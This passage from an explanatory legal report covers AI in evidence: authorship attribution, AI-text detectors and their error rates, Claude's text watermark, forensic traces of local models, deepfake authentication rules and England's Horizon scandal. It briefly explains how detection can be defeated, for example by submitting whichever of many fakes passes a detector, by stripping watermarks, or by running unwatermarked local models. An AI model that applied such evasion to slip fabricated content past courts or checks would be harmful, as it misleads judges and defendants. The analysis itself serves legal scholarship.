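Short messages are the most obvious problem. Barlow and colleagues tested texts and chat messages from 46 people, using 100 to 500 words of each kind of text. With about 100 words of known writing, the new formula had an error score above 1, which made it worse than useless, and the other two methods had scores above 0.9. With at least 200 words of each kind, all three did fairly well. A blackmail text that reads "pay by Friday or else" has only five words, too few for any method to do much with.

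The former employee's work emails, such as a request to a colleague for a spreadsheet, are also a different kind of writing from a threat demanding $50,000. Masking hides the topic, but it can't remove that difference.

The choice of reference texts can also mislead a jury. Suppose the defendant is Scottish and the disputed email contains "outwith", an everyday Scottish word for "outside". If the reference texts all come from Americans, the word will count heavily against her, though it would count just as heavily against any other Scottish writer. The jury might not learn that unless the defence asked who wrote the reference texts.

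Experts also need pairs of texts by different authors for calibration. They can pair other people's writing with either the disputed email or the suspect's known emails. The two choices can produce systematically different likelihood ratios, and researchers haven't settled which is better.

Even a well-calibrated system makes mistakes. Ghatpande and colleagues tested several methods on 2,287 Japanese bloggers, using two posts of about 1,000 characters from each. Their best combination had a cost of 0.32, but it gave one pair of posts by the same person a ratio of about 250 in favour of different authors. It also gave one pair by different people a ratio of about 65 in favour of a single author, which is not far below the 100 in the extortion case.

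The highest correct ratio in that test was about 10²⁸. A test on 2,287 people can't confirm a number that large, just as a test on 300,000 people couldn't confirm a DNA ratio in the trillions. The blogger whose writing produced that ratio put commas almost everywhere, a habit anyone could notice and copy.

### When a model chose the words

All of this assumes that one person chose the words. If the former employee had a chatbot draft the demand but wrote her work emails herself, the comparison would measure the chatbot's style against hers, and the result would probably wrongly point away from her.

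If the suspect also used the chatbot for her work emails, the score might be high, but it would be high for any colleague who used the same chatbot. The reference texts would not show this unless their authors had used it too. An expert therefore needs to find out how the suspect wrote her "known" emails, which was seldom an issue before 2023.

Studies in Mikros's review found that language models write more standard grammar than people do, so even light polishing by a model may remove the odd habits that an expert relies on to identify an email's author. Barlow and colleagues' collections consist of human writing, much of it older than ChatGPT, so their results don't show how well the method works on polished text.

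An impostor can also deliberately imitate someone's writing style. Jamie Starbuck, a British man who murdered his wife Debbie, sent emails in her name so people would think she was alive. He had noticed that she liked semicolons, and he used even more of them than she did. In the raw LambdaG score, each extra semicolon can count as further evidence that Debbie was the author. The new formula reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

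A model might imitate more carefully than Starbuck did. Mikros cites studies in which GPT-4o's literary imitations could still be told apart from the real authors' work, and in which models struggled to copy ordinary people's style from a few samples. He also cites signs that newer models were getting closer. Those studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what an impostor could do in December 2026.

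The defence can use the likelihood ratio to make this point. The ratio of 100 compares how probable the text is if she wrote it with how probable it is if someone else wrote it in their own style. If the defence claims that the contractor gave a chatbot her emails and asked for a threat in her style, the expert has to work out how probable the text is under that hypothesis instead. If the imitation was good, the ratio could be close to 1.

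### Detectors of AI text

An AI text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. Some detectors learn from examples of human and machine writing, and others measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose likely words.

Published error rates vary enormously and go out of date quickly. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that one early detector flagged about 7 percent of human texts, and that Turnitin, which many universities use, acknowledged in 2023 that it wrongly flagged 4 percent of human-written sentences. A 4 percent rate sounds low, but if the errors were independent, a human essay of 25 sentences would have a 64 percent chance of containing at least one flagged sentence:

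1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64

Detectors wrongly flag some groups' writing much more often than others'. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written.

Commercial detectors have improved since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that Pangram, one of the newer products, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. Mike Perkins, who studies academic integrity, still calls these tools "not fit for purpose" in Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). His own tests covered Turnitin, GPTZero and Copyleaks, whose accuracy fell further when the AI text had been altered to seem more human. Both findings may be right, because the products differ. A judge would need the error rate for the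 version used in the case, measured on the same kind of text and on output from the AI models in use at the time.

Some classifiers are also designed to identify the specific model. Mikros cites one that distinguished code by GPT-4.1 from code by GPT-4o, two closely related OpenAI models, with more than 97 percent accuracy. Such a classifier normally chooses from a fixed list of models, so it may attribute code from an unlisted model to one on the list with high confidence.

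Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of AI-written emails and 2 percent of human ones. A flag on the extortion email would have a likelihood ratio of 45 in favour of AI writing. But the jury has to decide whether the former employee or someone else sent it, and if the other suspects are as likely to use a chatbot as she is, the flag's likelihood ratio on that question is 1.

American courts do not seem to have decided whether a detector's result is reliable enough under Rule 702 to prove who or what wrote a text. The closest rulings concern students. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge considered the case of Orion Newby, an autistic freshman whose history essay Turnitin scored as 100 percent AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which found a 0 percent chance of AI writing.

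The judge annulled the university's finding, mostly for reasons unrelated to detectors. Newby's professor had suggested in an email that he keep contesting the accusation, and the official who issued the finding also handled the appeal. The university had also denied Newby an adviser. Marber faulted the university for ignoring the two favourable results, but she didn't decide whether any of the three detectors worked. The two results that disagreed with Turnitin's don't prove that Newby wrote the essay, since nobody had shown that those detectors were more accurate.

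The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after faculty thought his answers in a 2024 exam showed signs of AI. A federal judge dismissed his due process claim (Mealey's, *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case*, 2025). In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported it (Brown, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, 2026). GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists GPTZero alongside faculty judgment as the basis of the accusation. The university's own guidance, *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors*, doesn't recommend any detector.

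These judges asked whether a university had acted rationally and followed its own rules, and left much of the fact-finding to the university. Neither decision helps a prosecutor much, because a criminal court has to decide for itself whether the method is reliable.

### Watermarks

A watermark can give much better evidence than a detector that guesses from style. When a language model writes, several words would often work equally well as the next one. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could choose "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but a watermarked model uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check how often the words in the text match the ones the key would produce.

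Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text that Anthropic introduced to comply with the EU's AI Act.

In a simplified example where every free choice is between two words, human writing will agree with the watermark's key about half the time, and watermarked writing perhaps three quarters of the time. This difference is easier to distinguish from chance in a longer text.

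| Free choices | Choices that agree with the key | Chance of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 2 percent |
| 200 | 150 | Less than one in a trillion |

A long watermarked essay could be very strong evidence that Claude chose many of its words. A watermarked 400-word extortion email would be weaker evidence, and its strength would depend on how many free word choices the email contained. Names, figures and fixed phrases leave almost no choice.

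A positive result would still leave most of the prosecution's question unanswered, because the watermark contains no information about the user. It also can't show whether Claude wrote the email or heavily edited a human draft. Claude's translation of a person's writing carries the mark too, so the defence could argue that the real author wrote the demand in Portuguese and asked Claude to translate it into English.

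A negative result proves even less, because the sender may have used another company's model, rewritten the text or used Claude for too little of it for the watermark to be detected. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, most Claude models now add the watermark, but some older ones may not do so reliably when a user changes settings such as the temperature. The email may also have been written before Anthropic introduced the watermark.

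The detector is currently in private preview. Anthropic names regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers among the groups that can apply to use it, but doesn't mention defence lawyers. Police might therefore be able to test the extortion email while the former employee's lawyer could not, unless the lawyer found a researcher with access. A judge should be reluctant to admit a result that only one side can check, and the prosecution would also need someone to testify about how often the test flags human writing.

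No American court appears to have ruled on a text watermark yet. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, considers their use outside court in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). He argues that a watermark shows only that someone used AI, not how they used it, and that people who used it reasonably will face accusations of cheating. A juror could likewise mistake a watermark on an email for a sign of dishonesty.

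A watermark could be more useful to the linguist, because finding one in the extortion email would give her good reason to doubt any comparison with the former employee's own style.

### Models on the suspect's own computer

Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that picks its words and can usually leave out the watermark. The computer may then hold better evidence than the text. Murtuza tested how much of that evidence survives by giving three programs for running such models the same ten prompts, shutting the machine down and examining the disk.

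| Program | Recovered from the disk |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | Every prompt and answer, with the times and the model's name |
| Ollama | Every prompt typed at its command line, but no answers |
| llama.cpp | Prompts typed as part of the launch command, but none from an interactive session |

Ollama's prompt history also omitted anything another program sent to the model. For an interactive llama.cpp session, an investigator may have to copy the computer's memory while the program is running. An empty history is therefore poor evidence that the suspect didn't use a model.

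If police found the text of the extortion email in an LM Studio conversation on the former employee's laptop, dated an hour before the company received it, that would be far stronger evidence than any style comparison or watermark. It would tie the message to the laptop, though prosecutors would still have to show who was using it. Any prompts she wrote would be her own statements, so the hearsay rule would not stop prosecutors from using them against her. They could authenticate the copied file in the usual way, with hashes and a certificate.

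The conversation files are readable text, so a user can edit or delete them. An examiner should compare them with any separate LM Studio server logs and with the operating system's records of when the program ran. If the model file is still there, the examiner can also calculate the probability that this model would write those exact words in answer to the saved prompt. A few edits by hand would lower that probability, but an unedited email should stand out clearly from what other models would have written.

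The same traces could clear her. LM Studio lets users chat about documents, and it keeps text extracted from them, sometimes after the user has deleted the originals. If the contractor had given the program twenty of her emails to imitate, parts of them might still be on his computer. Police would find them only if they searched his computer as well as hers.

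## What if the evidence itself may have been fabricated with AI?

Suppose the contractor in the payroll case gives the company a 40-second recording of a phone call. A woman who sounds like the former employee says, "I copied the salaries, and nobody will ever prove it." The company's expert hashes the file, an AI tool transcribes every word correctly, and a speaker-comparison program matches the voice to samples of hers with a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

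If the contractor made the recording with a voice-cloning program, it is a deepfake, an item that someone has fabricated or altered with generative AI and passed off as genuine. In that case, none of this work is evidence of a confession. The hash shows only that nobody has changed the fake since the expert received it, and the transcript accurately records words she never spoke. The ratio compares her voice with someone else's natural voice, and a good clone would match her samples too.

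### A sincere witness and a good fake

Rule 901 applies its usual low standard to recordings, and anyone who knows a voice may identify it. The company could therefore call a colleague who sat beside the former employee for six years, and the colleague would honestly testify that the voice is the former employee's. Cross-examination would probably not reveal a fabrication, because the colleague would be neither lying nor misremembering.

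In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal settlement dispute in Virginia, the defendant said a recorded call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, who drafts for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks this standard is too low when someone alleges a deepfake, because a good one can fool people who know the voice. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article that raises a broader concern that the evidence rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic.

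Two state high courts reached different results in 2026. In *Matter of M.S.*, New York's Court of Appeals considered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. It held 4–3 that the party offering the videos had not authenticated them. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority gave this little weight, reasoning that fabricators usually start from real pictures of real places. Judge Singas dissented, objecting that the majority was demanding expert testimony to rebut a baseless claim.

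*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which Iowa's Supreme Court upheld a conviction. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept, and she recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video, but the court held that her testimony was enough because the defence had no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage.

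How much a matching room proves depends on who could have copied it. A stranger would struggle to reproduce the woman's bedroom, but someone who had photographed it could do so easily.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

The Committee's working draft would add a special procedure to Rule 901:

1. A party who claims that someone fabricated an item with generative AI, in whole or in part, must present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication.
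2. If the party does so, the judge may admit the item only if its proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The former employee's lawyer could not trigger the inquiry just by saying that voices are easy to clone. He might succeed with phone company records that list no call between her and the contractor that day. The company would then need more than the colleague's testimony, which is ordinarily not enough at this point under the draft note. It might offer the contractor's phone, with the original file and a matching entry in the call log. If the evidence on each side were equally strong, the judge would exclude the recording, whereas today a judge would normally leave the question to the jury.

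Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that in September Capra proposed adding a list of facts that could support a challenge:

- missing or odd metadata (the data a file carries about its own origin, such as the date and device)
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or traces of compression
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone an opportunity to tamper
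- audio glitches, or sound out of step with the picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight signs concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The rest concern the file's history and the surrounding facts, which is sensible as fakes improve. But several also appear in genuine evidence. A real video forwarded through a messaging app may well arrive compressed, without its metadata or the original file, so a judge cannot simply count the signs.

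The draft does not settle whether the former employee could trigger the inquiry just by swearing that she never made the call. A jury may believe a single witness, so her testimony is arguably evidence sufficient to support a finding. If so, almost anyone willing to testify could force the proponent to meet the higher standard. If her testimony is not enough, an innocent person with no access to the contractor's phone may have no other evidence. Rule 104(d) would at least let a criminal defendant testify on this point without being cross-examined on other issues in the case.

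The limit to *generative* AI creates another problem. If the contractor had cut up her old voicemails by hand and rearranged the words, the recording would be just as false, but only the ordinary low standard would apply. Capra prefers the narrow wording because "artificial intelligence" could also cover harmless sharpening filters, and he expects standard tools to detect cruder fakes more easily. That is reasonable, but the narrow wording requires a challenger to show something about how the fake was made, which she may have no way of knowing.

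Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, thinks no new rule is necessary. He argues that as fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will judge them by the witness who supplied them. Capra replies that deepfakes will fool many jurors in the meantime, and that a general distrust of video would lower the value of genuine and false recordings alike.

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, urged the Committee to adopt a dedicated rule. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) suggests that judges instead use the existing rules, holding a hearing long before trial and using Rule 403 to weigh the harm a recording would do if it turned out to be fake. Judges could do this now, but Rule 403 favours admission, while the draft rule would make the proponent prove authenticity.

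In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided that an amendment on deepfakes was not yet warranted, but that it would keep a draft, Rule 901(c), ready in case one became necessary. The committee discussed deepfakes again in Boston on October 15 but has not approved the draft. Law360 suggests that officials may shelve the judiciary's AI project, which would stall both Rule 901(c) and proposed Rule 707.

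### Fifteen judges and one indictment

The Committee waited mainly because it could find few cases. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most arose in civil cases.

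Even these numbers may include cases that do not belong. The researchers could trace only four of the cases, and one of those turned out to be a dispute about a zoomed-in clip. Five of the 15 judges who had faced a challenge wanted a new rule, compared with 55 percent of those who had never seen one, though 15 is a small group.

The survey counted challenges, so it missed every fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which hear most family and criminal cases, and more than half of the invited judges did not respond. Some disputes never appear in the court file because the parties settle them informally or the judge rules orally.

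One judge's answer led the researchers to a fabrication that no court had caught. A confidential informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the file contains no explanation or ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The facts emerged in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*.

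Nobody has shown that generative AI produced the informant's material. Draft Rule 901(c) would not have covered material edited by other means, and it would not have bound the grand jury either way. The case does show that a falsehood can get past investigators and prosecutors without appearing in any court ruling, so a survey of rulings would miss it.

### Mendones and the duty to check

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness, Geri Haas, speaking in their favour. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with a genuine video of Haas. The accent, pauses and gestures differed, and the mouth movements did not match the words. One photograph showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background taken from a doorbell camera. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although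 the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has.

In September 2025 Judge Kolakowski ended the plaintiffs' case to punish them for offering deepfakes. She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra calls the videos some of the worst deepfakes ever. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a judge can catch a bad fake when she has a genuine recording to compare it with, but not of much more.

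Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires a lawyer to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that evidence was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing this. In the payroll case, the company's lawyer would presumably have to ask the contractor how he made the recording and whether he still had the phone.

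That question is easy to ask, and a person who has made a fake may struggle to answer it. But the duty applies to lawyers, not to people who represent themselves. It also does not change the standard for admitting the item, and a careful lawyer could check the recording and still be fooled.

### Is "this is a deepfake" a reliable finding?

When an expert testifies that a recording is fake, her method must satisfy Rule 702, like any other forensic method. Many detection programs give a score, such as an 86 percent likelihood that a video is fake. Kennedys' *86% fake*, a law firm article that Capra quotes at length, objects that these scores come without alternative explanations. Compression or odd lighting in a genuine video could produce the same score.

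Detectors tend to do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and worse on others. When TrueMedia.org, a non-profit, tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on the usual accuracy measure than they had on older test sets. Commercial products did better but were still less accurate than human analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then.

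General chatbots often fail to recognise AI-generated videos. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, made 20 videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and showed them to three chatbots. Grok failed to recognise them as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent. Gemini did recognise all five images it was shown from Google's own generator after their visible watermarks were removed, probably because Google also embeds an invisible watermark.

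A clean result can be worthless even from a good detector. Suppose a program catches 90 percent of fake recordings and clears 95 percent of genuine ones. A clean result would then be 9.5 times more probable for a genuine recording than for a fake one. But the contractor could buy the same program, make twenty versions of the call, and submit one that passed:

```
chance that at least one fake passes:  1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88
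likelihood ratio of a clean result:    0.95 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1
```

The calculation assumes that each version passes or fails independently. Versions from one cloning program would tend to pass or fail together, so he might need more attempts or another program. Either way, an expert should consider who could have tested a recording first before reporting that it "passed."

At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. The IBTimes UK article *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) leads with the industry warning, but the panel also included academic specialists in detection, such as Hany Farid. Anderson and Norder have both worked on labelling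 media at its source, the main alternative to detection. They know the models well, but Anderson's remark is a prediction.

Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian project that is building a free tool for courts and people without lawyers, which combines several detection methods. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results in Two Tests* reports that laboratory results were encouraging, but that in two real-world attempts the algorithms disagreed too much to guide a user. A judge faced with such disagreement could not simply follow the majority without knowing which algorithms work on that kind of file. Grossman also said that files may have been compressed or stripped of metadata before anyone examines them.

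Checking a file's origin is usually more promising than judging its appearance. Craig Ball's guide to detecting fakes, which EDRM (2026) introduces, treats metadata as the last line of defence. People can edit metadata, so a single file's metadata is weaker evidence than the records of the device it came from. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner, prefers to examine the phone itself. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others with consistent names, times and locations, while a faked screenshot of a threat may have no matching entry in the message database. The other side's expert can repeat these checks. The checks can still fail if someone photographs an AI image on a screen, because the phone will record a genuine photograph.

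Some cameras now attach a cryptographic signature to each image when they take it, under a standard called C2PA. As with a text watermark, a valid signature can help a great deal, but a missing one proves very little because most photographs offered as evidence have none.

The problem is hardest for prosecutors when the fake is itself the crime. In September 2026, a jury acquitted an influencer, Jaxen Cole, in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated, though the jurors' reasons can't be determined from the verdict alone.

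### When genuine evidence is called fake

The same technology also helps people disown real recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend, because a liar gains from public awareness of deepfakes even if nobody has faked anything. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that warns Canadian judges against accepting a claim of fabrication merely because the technology exists, or dismissing it without proper consideration.

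A claim of fabrication is easy to make but can take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who sued over a confrontation with casino security in Las Vegas argued that deepfake speech had been inserted into the footage. His main evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The police supplied a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino's owner supplied a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage herself before rejecting the claim.

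Judges have a few ways to limit unsupported claims that evidence is fake. They can refuse to open an inquiry without specific evidence, as Iowa's courts did in *Amyda*. They can also exclude general demonstrations of how evidence can be faked. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Judges can also act on baseless claims in closing arguments. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York threw out a judgment for the defendant after the defendant's lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

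Judges do not use these powers consistently. Amyda's lawyer could still tell the jury that the video was fake. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal judge in California refused to let a defendant inspect the wiretap equipment but left him free to argue fabrication to the jury. Capra considers this "less than ideal", because the jurors then hear an unsupported accusation. It is also unsatisfactory for a defendant whose accusation is true, since inspecting the equipment might have proved it.

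These limits cannot stop an accused person from denying that she spoke. In the payroll case, the lawyer should not merely tell jurors that any recording might be fake. But if the former employee testifies that she never made the call, her testimony is evidence he can argue from, and the jury has to decide whether to believe her or the recording.

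## How do legal systems outside the United States treat these findings?

If the payroll server had been in London and English prosecutors had charged the former employee, the judge would have started by assuming that the server was working properly when it made its log. Her lawyer would have had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about the machine. This assumption helped the Post Office, a state-owned company, convict hundreds of innocent people, and English lawyers and politicians are still arguing about how to replace it.

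### The presumption that a computer was working

English judges have long presumed that mechanical instruments such as speedometers and traffic lights work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so an engineer does not have to testify in every motoring case.

Parliament once set a stricter rule for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes. A statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. Since 2000 the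 common law presumption has covered computers too. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the Commission wrongly generalised from basic breath-alcohol devices. The criticism is fair, since a breath-testing device does one job and an operator can check it against a sample of known strength. Nobody can check a national accounting network that way, because there is no known right answer for each branch on each evening.

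English law also requires the prosecution to prove that information a person supplied to a machine was accurate if the machine's output depends on it, under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. The agent relied on the staff list to name the former employee, so prosecutors would have to prove that the list was accurate. The section expressly does not change the presumption about machines.

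### What happened with Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Staff entered sales, payments and cash deliveries, and the system calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the till held less, the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, usually had to make up the difference. The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions for theft and false accounting.

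A fault in Horizon could create a false shortfall, as happened in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015. A sub-postmistress tried to record an £8,000 cash delivery, the screen froze, and she kept pressing Enter. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so her branch seemed to be £24,000 short although no money was missing.

*UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) links Horizon to more than 700 prosecutions, roughly the number the Post Office brought itself. Cases brought by other bodies take the total past 900. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

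The presumption mattered because sub-postmasters saw only the balance, while Fujitsu held the records of known faults. A sub-postmaster who said the computer was wrong had no evidence to support the claim. Many pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

The Horizon convictions had other causes too. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence called an expert who raised possible faults in the system, and the Post Office responded with evidence from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal later cleared her and the others, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew about the faults.

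Section 69 might not have prevented the subpostmasters' convictions either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective could satisfy it without technical expertise, by testifying that the shop's computer had given no trouble. A Post Office manager could have given the same testimony about Horizon.

Post Office branches used an earlier program, Capture, from 1992 to 1999, while section 69 was still in force. In a March 2026 House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Labour peer Lord Beamish described Capture as a faulty program that relied on corrupted floppy disks. He counted fewer than 30 cases, the first of which was going to the Court of Appeal against the Post Office's opposition. He blamed the idea that a computer cannot be wrong, and described a judge who dismissed out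 of hand a postmistress's argument that the computer was wrong. But if people went to prison over Capture's figures while prosecutors had to show that the computer was operating properly, either the old test was a weak safeguard or courts applied it weakly.

### The call for evidence and its aftermath

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice invited views on the presumption until April 15. It proposed changing the law only for evidence that software generates, including AI output, and not for evidence that a device merely captures or records. The change would cover Horizon's accounts and automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts or phone extraction reports.

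In the payroll case, the server's log would probably be out of scope and the agent's accusation in scope. Andrea Roth proposed roughly the same line for the American draft rule when she suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions". Items between these two are harder to classify. A phone extraction report seems like a plain copy, but a language model that prepares one may miscopy an address, and excluding all extraction reports from scope would leave that error under the presumption.

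Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that both the old section 69 and the current presumption are unsuitable for AI, because AI systems give probabilistic answers. A model can be technically "operating properly" and still identify the wrong person. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, while the judge who tried the Horizon civil case warned that there was no simple replacement. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, describes an IT bug in the courts' own administration that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

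Ministers have since acknowledged the problem but have not changed the law. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed reinstating section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) records the minister, Baroness Levitt, accepting that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants. She objected that the amendment would also cover text messages, medical records and driver licensing printouts, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She seemed more open to a rule for convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. The government was still evaluating the responses it had received ten months earlier.

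Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, pointed out that a Conservative minister and a Labour one had given almost the same answer in 2024. In her view, if computer evidence is widespread, that is a reason to test it.

Chakrabarti's March 2026 version addresses much of Levitt's objection. According to the text in Parallel Parliament, it would have removed the presumption and made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Routine text messages would still have been admitted as they are now, since the defence rarely disputes them. But she withdrew this amendment too, and the bill became law on April 29 without it.

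Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, left a meeting with the minister believing that she would use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. But the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered the regulation of expert witnesses in June 2026. Its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) records the committee's view that rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so rules probably could not reverse it, though they could usefully require prosecutors to give notice of computer evidence and list its known faults. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which mostly took effect on October 5, leave the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

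### English checks on experts and laboratories

If prosecutors call an examiner, she faces a separate test. In 2011 the Law Commission proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence. The government declined to legislate, so the senior judges put much of the proposal into the Criminal Practice Directions, whose current version dates from May 2023. They list factors for a judge deciding whether expert opinion is reliable enough to admit:

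- the extent and quality of the data, and the validity of the methods used to obtain it
- whether the expert explains how safe any inference is
- whether she allows for the method's margin of uncertainty
- whether others with relevant expertise have reviewed the material
- how far she relies on material outside her own field
- whether she had complete information and took account of all of it
- where her view falls within the range of expert opinion
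- whether she followed established practice, or explained why not

These factors overlap heavily with *Daubert* and Rule 702, but two of them apply unusually well to AI. An examiner who knows server logs and adopts a language model's conclusion is relying on material outside her own field. If the AI agent read only half of the log, her information was also incomplete.

The side calling an expert must also disclose anything it knows that might undermine the reliability of the expert's opinion. In June, the rule committee agreed that experts' reports should state what regulation applies to the expert, or that none does, but it postponed a final decision. None of this applies when a prosecutor offers a computer-generated balance without an expert.

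England also regulates forensic laboratories. The Forensic Science Regulator, a statutory office, publishes a code for people who carry out listed forensic activities in criminal cases, including the examination of digital devices. The second version, the Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), took effect on October 2, 2025, according to *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice* from UKAS, the national body that accredits laboratories. The code requires laboratories to validate their methods and generally requires accreditation for the activities it regulates.

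The code regulates activities, so it still applies when a laboratory switches from a keyword search to an AI tool. The laboratory would have to show that the tool works for its intended use. That is harder with a hosted model, because every update by the provider arguably requires a new validation.

Each report must carry a declaration, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* sets out the wording. An expert may declare compliance, compliance under the special provisions for new or rarely used methods, or non-compliance. If she declares non-compliance, she must attach details of it and of the steps she took to reduce the risk. FCN's *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026), a note from a police forensic network, explains that the declaration reflects the combined status of all the activities in the report. A laboratory that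 copied the former employee's laptop by an accredited method but sorted the files with an unvalidated AI tool presumably could not declare the whole report compliant.

This helps a defence lawyer learn about the weak step without having to guess that it exists. A court may take a breach of the code into account but does not have to exclude the evidence.

### Judges who weigh instead of excluding

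Most legal systems in the European Union have fewer rules than the United States about what a court may hear. Under the principle of free evaluation of evidence, judges consider nearly everything and decide how much weight to give each item. Germany's code of criminal procedure requires the court to decide based on its free conviction, formed from the whole hearing. In France, the parties may generally prove an offence by any means, and the judge decides based on an "innermost conviction".

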